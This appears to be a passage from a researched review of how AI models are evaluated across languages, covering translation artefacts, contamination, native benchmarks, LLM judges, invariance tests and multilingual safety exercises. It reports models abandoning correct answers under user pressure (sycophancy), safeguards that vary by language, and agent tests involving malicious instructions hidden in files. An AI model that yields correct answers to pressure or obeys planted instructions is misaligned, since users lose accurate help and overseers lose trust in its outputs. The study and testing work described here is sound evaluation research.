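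Uppadhyay and colleagues give a headline figure of 36% for the share of languages that appear in only one dataset, and in one passage of their audit they give the count as 48 of 219, or 37%. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because 48 of 219 is 22%, and 36% would be about 79 languages. With either count, dozens of languages have no second dataset to check results against.

### Wrong and unnatural wording

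Suppose a British test asks an assistant to move an appointment to "half six", which means 6:30. A word-for-word German translation gives *halb sechs*, which means 5:30. An assistant that understands the German would book 5:30, but an answer key carried over from English would mark that wrong and give the point to a weaker model that interpreted the phrase as if it were English.

Translationese, the unnatural wording of translated text, is harder to notice because it isn't wrong. A translator might turn "Please cancel my meeting on Friday" into *Kripya shukravaar ki meri baithak radd karen*. That is correct Hindi, but many people in Delhi would say something closer to *Meri Friday wali meeting cancel kar do*. A model could pass a test written in the first style and still fail on requests phrased in the second.

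Native speakers who reviewed the machine translations for Singh and colleagues edited 36.9% of the questions they checked. Some edits only improved fluency, so this is not an error rate, but it suggests that raw machine translation needs a lot of correction. Professional translators worked on 14 languages and volunteers on 11 more. A language needed only 50 human-translated questions, out of about 14,000, to be included in the volunteers' group.

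Google Translate produced the Igbo version, so translation errors may account for some of the points Sonnet 4.6 lost. But Gemini 3 Pro scored only 6 points lower in Igbo than in English on the same exam. If translation errors hurt both models about equally, they can explain at most 6 of the 16 points Sonnet lost.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared human and machine translations of the same questions in 30 languages. All 11 models tested scored lower on average with the machine translations, by up to 5.8 points. For some models, the drop in a single language exceeded 20 points. But average scores in Russian, Swedish and Urdu were higher with the machine translations, so human translation isn't a perfect standard either.

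Translation quality also seems to affect how well a benchmark predicts which models users prefer. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared benchmark rankings with users' votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). Global-MMLU, with its human translations, matched the votes better than a fully machine-translated version of the same exam.

### Questions about somebody else's country

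Even a perfectly translated benchmark still tests the subject matter of the original questions. One accounting question in MMLU is about when an implied warranty arises under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales in the United States. A model that answers it correctly in Yoruba shows that it can handle American commercial law in that language, but it may still fail on questions about a customer's rights in Lagos. Questions in another part of the exam require the model to judge behaviour by "moral standards in the US", and a faithful translator has to keep that instruction.

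Singh and colleagues took 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and had at least three people label the knowledge each one required. By majority vote, 28% needed cultural or regional knowledge, or in a few cases knowledge of an English dialect. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. The share that depended on culture or region was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics.

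The 28% figure gives every subject equal weight, so the share in the full exam could differ. The labels were also broad, since annotators were told to count Western philosophy and logical fallacies as cultural knowledge, although students in Seoul study them too.

Culturally sensitive questions do not necessarily lower a model's score. On the full labelled sample, models did better on these questions than on the others, probably because more of them came from the humanities and social sciences, where the models were stronger. A company can therefore report a good average score in Yoruba that comes partly from correct answers about American history.

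Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on all the labelled questions, and separately on the culturally sensitive ones and the rest. Compared with the overall ranking, the ranking on the sensitive questions had an average of 5.7 changes per language, and the ranking on the rest had 3.4. Culture may be part of the reason, but the rest made up 72% of all the labelled questions, so their ranking was bound to be closer to the overall one. The two groups also covered different subjects, with the humanities making up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the others.

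### Answers learned in English

MMLU has been public since 2020, so a model may have seen its questions in training. If the model saw a question with its answer, option C, then C is normally also the right answer in the Igbo version, because translators usually leave the options in their original order. A model that recognises the question can choose C without working out the answer, and perhaps without understanding every word. This is contamination through the English original, and Uppadhyay and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues (2024) showing that contamination can cross from one language to another.

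Uppadhyay and colleagues tested nine datasets for contamination, using seven open models. Their main method compares a model's performance on each original question with its performance on nine paraphrases. Clearly better performance on the original suggests that the model has memorised the wording. The method flagged 68% of model-language combinations on PAWS-X, a 2019 test of whether two sentences mean the same thing; 46% on MGSM, a 2022 set of translated school maths problems; and 1.7% on Global-MMLU. A test at the 5% significance level should flag about 5% of clean combinations by chance, so the Global-MMLU result is no sign of contamination.

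This comparison could miss the leak completely, because a model that had learned the answers in English should do equally well on an Igbo question and its Igbo paraphrase. The seven models were also fairly small, and none was a leading commercial assistant.

In a second method, the model must pick the exact original from a list that also includes three near-copies and the option "none of these". In some low-resource languages, the near-copies were so similar to the original that hardly any model could have told them apart, which would make a contaminated model look clean. Changing only the dataset name given with a set of English maths questions also shifted one model's recognition rate by 23 percentage points. Outsiders therefore have no dependable way to rule out contamination in a given language. Developers know more about their training data, but only 3 of the 23 model releases in the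 audit reported testing for contamination.

### Tests that begin in the language

A native test avoids translation errors because it is written in the language it tests. One such test, INCLUDE, takes its questions from local exams on subjects such as regional history and politics, according to *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025). It has versions in 44 languages. TUMLU is another native test, for Turkic languages. CulturalBench tests cultural knowledge with questions that people developed with AI help to expose models' weaknesses. Samiksha, a test of health chatbots, comes closest to everyday use because communities helped decide what it should contain.

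Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the tests with the strongest local grounding cover the fewest languages, while those with the widest coverage are mostly translations. Developers also rarely use the most local tests. Even INCLUDE appeared in only 4 of the 23 model releases.

Native tests make it harder to compare languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* gives the example of testing German with questions for a driving licence and French with questions on other topics. If the German score is higher, the model may be better at German or the driving questions may be easier. Hupkes and Bogoychev had the same problem even though they used one procedure for every language. Tagalog was the second easiest of their 31 languages, and they suspect that the people who wrote the Tagalog questions wrote easier ones.

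The round-trip study also compared three open models, each with and without thinking, on INCLUDE, which uses native exams. The ranking of these six versions was close to their ranking on an English knowledge test (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) but showed no positive relation to users' votes (−0.26). With only six versions, −0.26 could easily be chance. But the researchers also sorted one model's mistakes by hand, and in Bengali and Chinese more than 96% of its errors on INCLUDE came from not knowing a fact rather than misunderstanding the question. A good score on INCLUDE is therefore weak evidence that a model can write a clear message in Bengali.

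### Do native and translated tests rank models differently?

Translated benchmarks can show that a model works in another language, though often the difference is small. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages and on machine translations of MMLU into the same languages. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which, ignoring ties, is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

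| Native test | Language | τ | Models in both top fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| University entrance and professional exams (Skolprov) | Swedish | 0.89 | 5 |
| School exams | Estonian | 0.88 | 5 |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 5 |
| Public broadcaster's quiz | Norwegian | 0.85 | 4 |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 3 |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | 0.72 | 3 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 0.51 | 3 |

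Twenty-nine models make 406 pairs. With a τ of 0.89, the two tests rank roughly 22 of those pairs in opposite order, and with a τ of 0.51, roughly 100. A company choosing a model for Swedish exam questions would lose little by relying on the translated test, but one whose customers ask about Swedish celebrities and events, the subjects SwedishFacts covers, could easily pick the wrong model.

Even the high values make the translated tests look somewhat better than they are, because the models ranged from under 2 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest models tend to score highest on any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each native score from the model's size and its reading comprehension in the language, then checked whether adding the translated score improved the prediction. It did reliably for four of the seven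 tests. For the Danish citizenship test and the Estonian version of INCLUDE, the improvement depended on which model families were in the sample. For SwedishFacts there was no significant improvement, though 29 models are too few to rule out an improvement.

SwedishFacts was also the only test in the group that asked for a written answer instead of a choice between options, so the low agreement may come partly from the format. *MultiLoKo* gives some support to this explanation. It has one set of questions written by native speakers about topics of local interest and another translated from English, and both ask for short written answers. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that their 11 models ranked the same on both sets. But that ranking averages over many languages, which could hide disagreements within individual languages.

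The same switch changed the scores for individual languages a lot, by up to 22 points for GPT-4o, and changed which languages looked hardest. So a translated test may be good enough for choosing between models overall but still mislead a company about whether its product is ready for Finland or Bangladesh.

### The case for translation

Asking the same questions in every language makes it easier to tell a real gap in performance from chance. Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 questions correctly in English and 430 of 500 in Hindi, a gap of 4 percentage points. If the two sets contain unrelated questions, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 4 points, so there may be no real difference. Now suppose the questions are the same, and the model got 30 right only in English and 10 right only in Hindi. The gap is still 4 points, but the margin shrinks to about 2.5, because questions that are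 easy or hard in both languages no longer add noise. This works only if the translation is sound, since a bad translation also makes a question harder in only one language.

Translating a benchmark also takes much less work than writing a new one in each language. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev needed native speakers to write 500 questions in each of 31 languages, other people to review the questions, and two more to answer each one. A tester who already has an English benchmark needs only a translator and a reviewer for each new language.

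Translating in the opposite direction offers some of both advantages. Hupkes and Bogoychev also had their local questions translated into English. The Bengali set then moved from 26th easiest to 4th, which suggests that its questions were not unusually hard and that the models struggled with the language. Another possibility is that the models had read about those topics mainly in English. In either case, someone asking in Bengali would get worse answers than the model could give in English.

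### When a language model marks the answers

Multiple-choice questions are popular partly because a computer can mark them. For open answers, testers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's work. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) tested how closely such judges' scores match human scores in English, Spanish and Basque. The table shows the correlations for some of the judges on FLASK, a set of 2,000 answers that three people each scored from 1 to 5.

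| Judge | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Command A | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

Every judge did best in English. GPT-5.2 was clearly the strongest, but its typical error was about 1.2 points on the five-point scale, even in English.

This test of judges has the same weakness as other translated tests. People scored the English answers, and the researchers then machine-translated the answers and kept the scores. If the translation ruined a good answer, a judge would be right to give it a low mark but would appear to disagree with the humans. The true gap between English and Basque could therefore be smaller than in the table. On a second set of answers, with translations corrected by professionals, GPT-5.2's correlation still fell from 0.84 in English to 0.70 in Basque.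 However, the reference scores for that set were the marks GPT-4o had written the answers to deserve, rather than marks given by people.

Training can also improve a judge on one test while making it worse on another. Zubiaga and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Latxa, a model adapted for Basque, on scored answers. Its correlation in Basque rose from 0.75 to 0.83 on answers similar to its training examples but fell from 0.42 to 0.34 on FLASK. It also gave more top marks with each round of training. A company should therefore check a judge on the kind of answers its own product gives.

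Correlation with human scores isn't enough to check whether a judge's scores are comparable across languages. If a judge gives every Basque answer one point too many, its correlation with human scores for those answers doesn't change, but Basque looks a point better than it should compared with English.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers in both English and Yoruba. It also passes 10% of bad answers in English and 50% in Yoruba, because it often misses clumsy or wrong wording in Yoruba. If 90% of an assistant's English answers and 60% of its Yoruba answers are good, the judge will pass 82% in English (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 74% in Yoruba (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). The reported gap is then 8 points, although the real gap is 30.

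A tester who knows the judge's error rates can undo this:

share of good answers = (share passed − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Here *h* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *f* is the share of bad answers that it passes. With the Yoruba rates, the formula gives (0.74 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), which is the correct 60%. With the English rates, it gives 90%. Learning the Yoruba rates requires Yoruba speakers to mark a sample of the same answers. This human marking matters most in low-resource languages and on questions about local culture, where earlier studies cited by Uppadhyay and colleagues found that judges often agree poorly with people.

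One speaker per language is not enough, because native speakers also disagree with each other. For each language, Thellmann and colleagues asked three people whether each of 100 questions depended on local culture. All three agreed on 91% of the Estonian questions but only 65% of the Norwegian. GPT-5.2 labelled the same questions and matched the majority 91% of the time across the five languages and 86% in Norwegian.

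## Does a model behave the same when only the wording, the details or the language change?

A model often behaves differently, and other changes can do more damage than a change of language. In one test with school maths problems, changing the characters' names hardly affected the scores, but changing the numbers lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by about 14 points in both English and Twi, a language of Ghana. In another test, a small model abandoned correct answers under pressure from the user far more often in English than in Japanese. A benchmark that presents each question once, in one form, would miss both faults however many languages it covered.

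### How an invariance test works

In an invariance test, the tester takes a question with a known answer, changes something that shouldn't affect that answer, and counts how often a right answer becomes wrong. Suppose an assistant correctly moves a dental appointment to Friday. It should do the same if the dentist is Dr Okafor instead of Dr Smith, if the user mentions that it is raining, or if the request is in Hindi. Because the correct answer stays the same, the tester can turn one question into dozens of tests.

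The average score doesn't show how many answers changed. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and 74 after a change of wording. Six right answers may have become wrong, or 16 may have become wrong while ten wrong ones became right. In the second case, 26 answers changed between right and wrong, although the average fell by only six points.

Some right answers will also become wrong by chance, as they did on the ECLeKTic test of knowledge transfer. As a control, the tester therefore needs to ask the unchanged questions twice and count how many answers go from right to wrong. Only errors beyond that number count against the new wording.

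Ribeiro and colleagues popularised such tests with CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software. Mirzadeh and colleagues applied a related idea to maths in GSM-Symbolic (2025), which generates many versions of the same English school problem, and found that a model's score could vary a lot between versions. This is not strictly an invariance test, because new numbers change the answer, but the method of solution should stay the same. A pupil who can solve a problem about 16 eggs should be able to solve it for 25.

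### School problems with new names and numbers

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to nine languages: English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. They started from MGSM, the translated maths problems on which Uppadhyay and colleagues had found signs of memorisation. They turned 248 of its 250 English problems into templates, leaving out the two without digits. The templates can change the names, the numbers or both, each with or without an added irrelevant sentence. Each problem has five versions for each of these six kinds of change, which makes 7,440 questions per language.

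In one of the problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. The table shows the changes applied to this problem, with new numbers invented for illustration.

| Change | Details of the problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Janet, 16 eggs, $2 each | $18 |
| New name | Zainabu, 16 eggs, $2 each | $18 |
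| New numbers | Janet, 25 eggs, $3 each | $54 |
| New numbers and an irrelevant sentence | The same, but Janet's uncle also brings her 41 apples every week | $54 |

A model that subtracts the apples, or adds them to the goods for sale, has failed to work out which facts matter.

Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the templates in the other languages, and native speakers checked them. The speakers corrected fewer than 10% of the templates in Chinese, French and Japanese, but between 67% and 72% in the five African languages. Checking took almost 12 hours per language, which is a modest amount of work for a test that can generate new questions indefinitely.

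The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on the original problems, followed by the percentage with new numbers and an irrelevant sentence.

| Language | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.0 → 93.2 | 96.8 → 81.0 | 96.4 → 79.6 | 98.4 → 89.7 |
| Chinese | 93.5 → 93.5 | 89.9 → 79.0 | 89.9 → 76.8 | 92.3 → 88.1 |
| Swahili | 97.6 → 92.4 | 91.5 → 78.7 | 91.5 → 77.5 | 90.7 → 84.0 |
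| Igbo | 89.9 → 81.2 | 81.5 → 66.6 | 79.0 → 54.0 | 73.8 → 58.0 |
| Twi | 77.8 → 69.1 | 65.3 → 49.6 | 41.9 → 28.4 | 48.0 → 28.1 |

Most of the drop in scores came from the new numbers. Averaged over the nine languages, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.4 points with new names alone and by 13.6 with new numbers alone. The irrelevant sentence lowered it by another 2.4 points. Gemini 3.0 Pro's score fell by 1.1 points with new names and by 4.0 with new numbers.

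Xu and colleagues' conclusion that models are less robust in low-resource languages holds for Igbo, Yoruba and Twi, but not for Swahili. With new numbers and the irrelevant sentence, the median loss among five open models was 12 to 13 points in Igbo, Yoruba and Twi, 7.7 in English and 7.0 in Swahili.

The conclusion can also depend on how one measures the loss. When only the numbers changed, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about as many points in English (13.7) as in Twi (13.9), but its robustness by Rabanser and colleagues' ratio was lower in Twi (0.79) than in English (0.86).

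#### A different ranking

The changes also affected the models' ranking. When Xu and colleagues changed both names and numbers and added the irrelevant sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from third to seventh of 18 models. Its exact place is uncertain because the models in fifth to seventh place all scored between 70.1% and 70.5%, with margins of error of nearly two points.

The difference between groups of languages was larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked twelfth in the four high-resource languages but third in the five low-resource ones, while GPT-OSS 120B ranked third in the high-resource group and ninth in the low-resource group. Based on these rankings, GPT-OSS 120B would probably be the better of the two for customers in Tokyo, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Yoruba speakers in Lagos.

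One version of each problem was too few for a stable ranking. With three versions, the margins of error were about twice as wide as with five, and four of the top ten models changed rank when the researchers increased the number of versions from three to five. Ten versions gave much the same ranking as five, so the researchers recommend five.

#### Harder sums or memorised answers?

The scores may have dropped because the models had memorised the original answers, because the new sums were harder, or both. People who write school problems tend to choose convenient numbers. In the duck example, 9 × 2 becomes 18 × 3, and a model can understand the story but still get the second sum wrong.

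The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the errors that two models made on problems with new numbers. One problem could have several kinds of error. Gemini 2.5 Flash made calculation errors on 14.8% of the English problems and 10.8% of the Twi problems. It misunderstood the language of 0.8% of the English problems and 39.2% of the Twi problems. So its errors in English were usually in the calculation, while in Twi it often misread the problem.

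This sorting doesn't show whether the model could do the original sums or had merely seen their answers. A tester could find out by giving the model the calculations without the story, or by changing the numbers without making the sums harder.

Xu and colleagues told every model to explain its steps, but they switched off the models' thinking where they could and set it to the minimum elsewhere, which probably made calculation errors more common. Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B, two of the more robust models, always do some thinking, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash did none. This setting may explain some of the apparent difference in robustness.

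Newer models are not always more robust. With new numbers and the irrelevant sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 83% of its original average and Gemini 3.0 Flash kept 93%, although its thinking could not be switched off completely. Qwen 3 32B and its successor, Qwen 3.5 27B, both kept about 88%. All the leading models in the study now have successors, so their exact scores are a poor guide to today's assistants. The study is better evidence that a single fixed version of a test can overstate a model's ability and rank models in the wrong order.

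### Wording, format and the scoring rule

The format of a prompt can matter even when the problem stays the same. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, eight solved examples before each question. Its average rose from 67.0% to 67.8% on the original problems, and from 53.0% to 58.2% on versions with new numbers and an irrelevant sentence. Other models often did worse with the examples, so a comparison that uses one format for every model can favour some of them.

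Changing only the grammar of a prompt can also change a model's answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, asked models whether the witness to a minor crime would turn to the police, family or a neighbour. GPT-3.5 chose the police 13 percentage points less often when the prompt used "a car was broken into" instead of "someone broke into a car". GPT-3.5 is very old, and they describe these trials as exploratory, so the result is only an example of the fault and doesn't show how common it is.

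Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring method. If a program grades only the last number in each reply, it would accept "She earns $18" but reject "She earns $18 by selling 9 eggs". A new prompt that leads the model to write the second sentence more often would lower the model's score, although its answer has not changed. The risk grows in other languages, because a model may write the number in words or in Hindi digits that the program doesn't recognise.

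Multiple-choice tests can have a similar fault. Some compare the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, without asking it to write an answer. A new layout might shift those probabilities even if the model would explain the right answer in full when asked.

The scoring method doesn't seem to explain the maths results, at least for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose errors people checked. Two people per language reviewed its errors on one set of 248 Chinese problems and one set of Yoruba problems. They agreed with more than 90% of GPT-5.4's labels for each type of error, and with nearly all of its labels for calculation errors. A tester who finds a large effect of wording should likewise read a sample of the answers that became wrong before attributing the effect to the model.

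### Dialect and mixed language

Changing only the dialect is harder, because someone has to produce a second version that means the same and that people would really use. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute had this problem when it translated test prompts into Cantonese. Cantonese has no standard written form, and people write it in either traditional or simplified characters. The translation software kept switching to Mandarin and simplified characters, so a native speaker had to correct its output heavily. Without those corrections, the institute would have tested a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin and reported the result as Cantonese.

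Mizumoto and colleagues' comparison of standard Japanese with its dialects, described earlier, is a form of invariance test. A tester could do the same with a request to cancel a meeting in Delhi, writing it in Hindi script, in Hindi spelled with Latin letters, and in Hindi mixed with English words. If the assistant cancels the meeting for the first version but not the third, the mixing is the likely cause, provided that the failure recurs and native speakers agree that the versions mean the same thing.

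A translated prompt can also mix languages by accident. Vij and colleagues warn that this happens when English names are left in the translation, and that it makes a safety test less effective. A tester who wants to study pure Telugu, for example, ends up testing Telugu mixed with English names.

Tests should score the language of the reply separately. In the exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, models produced mixed-language replies to prompts in every language except English and French. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a later exercise with AI agents in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. One model replied in the language of the task at least 99% of the time, but another did so only about half the time in Telugu. An agent might complete a task correctly but describe what it did in a language that a Telugu speaker can't read.

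### Advice

Requests for advice have no single correct answer, but a person who asks about health or money in Hindi should get help as good as someone who asks in English. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 questions based on real chatbot conversations about topics such as health, business and education. They put the questions to five small and medium-sized open models in six languages and collected ten replies to each question. Another model, Command A, scored the replies out of five.

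Every model did best in English. Replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Aya 32B varied less between languages than the smaller Aya 8B.

The judge might have preferred English text, so the researchers translated some English replies into Hindi and some Hindi replies into English. The replies originally written in English still scored higher. This is good evidence that the content of the Hindi replies was worse, though only one judge scored them.

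The researchers also report extremely small p-values, but their test appears to treat the ten replies to each question as independent. More replies to the same 20 questions can provide strong evidence of a difference on those questions, but they don't show how the models would handle other questions.

The replies differed in cultural setting as well as quality. Jain and Chopra translated them into English and asked a judge to assign each to a culture, such as Indian, Chinese or Western. For most replies, the judge picked the culture associated with the original language, even though the questions contained no cultural details.

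Giving different advice in different languages can be reasonable. Someone who asks in Hindi how to start saving is quite likely to live in India, so advice about Indian banks may be more useful than advice about American ones. But a Hindi speaker in Leeds would need advice about British banks. To tell a sensible guess from a fault, a tester could add "I live in Leeds" to both the Hindi and the English question. Both replies should then refer to British banks.

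In the same study, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on translated questions about cultural facts differed significantly between languages. As a control, the researchers instead added strings of random characters to the questions. Accuracy fell, but it did not differ significantly between strings. The variation between languages was therefore larger than the variation between random strings. Translation errors could still account for some of it, because a bad translation can change what a question asks, while an added string leaves the question intact.

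### Stereotypes

Basu and Chakraborty gave 13 models a choice between a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated option, and asked which one most people would consider typical. They kept the options the same but changed the place, the year, the style of speech or the implied audience. In the most detailed test, each of 50 items appeared in 360 settings.

Presenting the statement as gossip made five of six models choose the stereotype more often, by three to seven percentage points. Describing an observer unlike the person in the scene made DeepSeek v3.2 choose the stereotype 13 points more often but hardly changed Claude Haiku 4.5's choices. A company that tested only one setting could therefore report a low rate of stereotyping for a product that stereotypes more often when customers add a little background.

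Some of these changes may be reasonable. Four of the six models chose the stereotype significantly more often when the scene took place in 1990 than in 2030. If most people held more stereotyped views in 1990, a model that answered the question literally should give different answers for the two years. The researchers accept that their test may measure knowledge of stereotypes rather than a tendency to act on them. A test of behaviour would have to ask the model to do something, such as choose between two equally qualified applicants.

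Translation had less effect than these English details. Basu and Chakraborty translated 2,000 items into Hindi and Chinese and gave them to four models. The rates differed from the English rates by at most 2.4 percentage points, and no difference was statistically significant. In a smaller trial with Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, the rates were within eight percentage points of the English rates.

On new items that the researchers generated in those three languages, however, the models never chose the stereotype in Swahili and almost never did in Yoruba. The researchers suspect that the models understood too little of the two languages, and they warn against reading the low rates as a lack of bias. But weak Swahili alone doesn't fully explain the result, because the same models chose stereotypes in items translated into Swahili about as often as in English. The new items may have been a different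 test, since even in English the models chose the stereotype in only 3% to 16% of them.

### Giving in to the user

An assistant that gives the right answer can still abandon it when the user objects. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. To measure it, a tester has to know whether the model was right before the user objected.

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models 100 questions from each of two benchmarks in six languages. They then applied four kinds of pressure, such as telling the model it was wrong or that most people disagreed. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that each model gave up on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

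| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 | 46 | 47 | 53 | 48 | 47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64 | 30 | 46 | 39 | 22 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 | 19 | 24 | 16 | 20 | 23 |

Qwen's first answers were correct for 70% of the questions in English and 60% in Japanese. But it gave up so many of its English answers when challenged that it started and stayed correct in only 25% of the English trials, compared with 54% of the Japanese ones. Someone relying on an ordinary benchmark would choose to use this model in English, but a user who tends to argue would do better in Japanese.

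The study doesn't establish why. Qwen may have learned to defer through feedback that was mostly in English, but Llama and GPT-5.4 mini don't show the same pattern, so the pattern is not a general effect of English. The study also left out low-resource languages.

A model is sometimes right to change its answer under pressure. When models in these trials changed an answer that was initially wrong, 40% to 45% of the changes led to the right one. A test that counts every change as sycophancy would penalise a model for accepting a fair correction. However, the users in these trials never proposed a particular wrong answer, and a model might give in more often to someone who did.

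The kind of pressure also mattered. GPT-5.4 mini gave up 39% of its right answers on TruthfulQA when the user flatly said it was wrong, but only 13% to 17% under the other three kinds of pressure. Presenters rarely contradict the assistant in a demonstration, so the audience has little chance to notice this fault.

Instructions helped more when they made the model reason than when they told it to stick to its answer. Pokharel and Agrawal told the models to translate the question into English, reason in English and reply in the original language. This lowered the rate at which they gave up right answers by 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Telling them to reason step by step lowered it by 13 to 33 points, so most of the benefit may come from the reasoning rather than the English. Either method would make a voice assistant reply more slowly.

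### Refusing harmful requests

An assistant that refuses a dangerous request in English should also refuse it in Korean. The national institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have jointly tested whether assistants do this. According to the UK AI Security Institute (2026), governments set up the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

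*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the network's second joint exercise, from February 2025. Singapore's institute tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The institutes translated or checked more than 6,000 prompts, some of them harmless, on subjects including crime, privacy and copyright. People who knew each language then judged whether the replies were safe and relevant.

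On average, one model gave acceptable replies 85% of the time and the other 74%. Vij and colleagues found that results outside English tended to be slightly worse, but stayed within roughly 10% to 15% of the English results for both models. Safeguards can therefore be weaker in some languages, but English was not always the safest. On requests about private information, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. This comparison exaggerates the gap a little, since the best of several languages will score high partly by chance.

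Testers should count changes in both directions, because averages can hide them. In the Cantonese tests, the Canadian institute found that the models were as likely to give an unacceptable reply only in Cantonese as only in English. The averages were therefore about the same, even though the language affected whether the replies to some requests were acceptable. Most of the disagreements came from differences in the content of the replies, not from the people judging them.

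Chance could explain some of those differences, because the reported results come from a single run in each language. Singapore repeated the test in English and Japanese and considered the runs consistent enough. In most languages, only a few people judged the replies. As with other open-ended tests, the LLM judge was not a safe substitute for human judges, and its verdicts differed from theirs on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages.

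*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a clearer gap in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts, but gave 35 unsafe replies (9.3%) to 375 translations of those prompts into five other languages. By the same calculation as for a streak of successes on stage, the true English rate could be as high as 3.9%, which is still well below 9.3%. However, the replies were labelled by an automatic classifier, which may itself make more mistakes outside English.

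#### When the model can act

The third joint exercise tested agents that could use simulated tools. They had to refuse fraudulent tasks, ignore malicious instructions hidden in files and complete harmless tasks without leaking private information. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) dates the exercise to July 2025, and Seah and colleagues report 156 tasks per model in each of nine languages.

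The agents did much worse than the chat models had. Depending on the language, the stronger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the weaker one 14% to 35%. English was slightly ahead overall, at about 40%, but only because of the stronger model. The researchers found no consistent pattern across languages. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 8 points in either direction, so many differences between languages could be due to chance.

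The overall pass rate combines safety with the ability to use tools, because an agent could fail either by behaving unsafely or by being unable to complete a harmless task. Agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. A more capable agent could therefore pass more of these tasks without being any better at refusing fraud.

Translation itself caused some failures. If a translator changes "Anna" to a local name in the request but not in the simulated address book, the agent can't find the contact, and the tester records a failure unrelated to how well the agent understands the language. Seah and colleagues found such mismatches and could not check every translated tool. Before comparing languages, a tester should confirm that a person can complete the task using the translated request and tools.

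It also matters who designs these tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that in the second exercise, Kenya's institute judged the Kiswahili (Swahili) replies and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models or define the measures. In the third exercise, Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks of its own. People who live with a particular kind of fraud are more likely to think of tasks that a translated benchmark would leave out.

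### When the answer should change

The right answer to some prompts in the second exercise depended on the country. One concerned the copyright of *The Waste Land*, a poem by T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965. The Canadian institute pointed out that copyright in his work expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a request that would break the law elsewhere can be lawful there. The poem is still protected in Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death.

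The language of a question doesn't show where the user is. The institute translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the replies as if the users were immigrants from Hong Kong living in Canada. A Cantonese speaker could equally be in London. If a model refuses to reproduce the poem without knowing the user's location, a tester can't fairly mark the refusal as right or wrong, although a helpful model might ask where the user is.

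How a model refuses may also change with the language. Vij and colleagues found that the models tended to avoid a blunt refusal in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where people might find it rude. In Cantonese, the models sometimes steered the user towards something lawful without refusing outright. A program that counted phrases such as "I can't help with that" would find fewer refusals in these languages, even if the models gave harmful help no more often.

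A tester can handle such cases by changing the language and the country separately. If a user in Toronto asks about the poem first in English and then in Cantonese, the legal answer should stay the same. If the user writes in Cantonese both times but moves from Toronto to London, the answer should change. CheckList calls the second kind of check a directional expectation test, because the tester predicts how the answer should change. A model that gives the same answer every time would pass the first check and fail the second.

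## What do trials with real users in real settings add?

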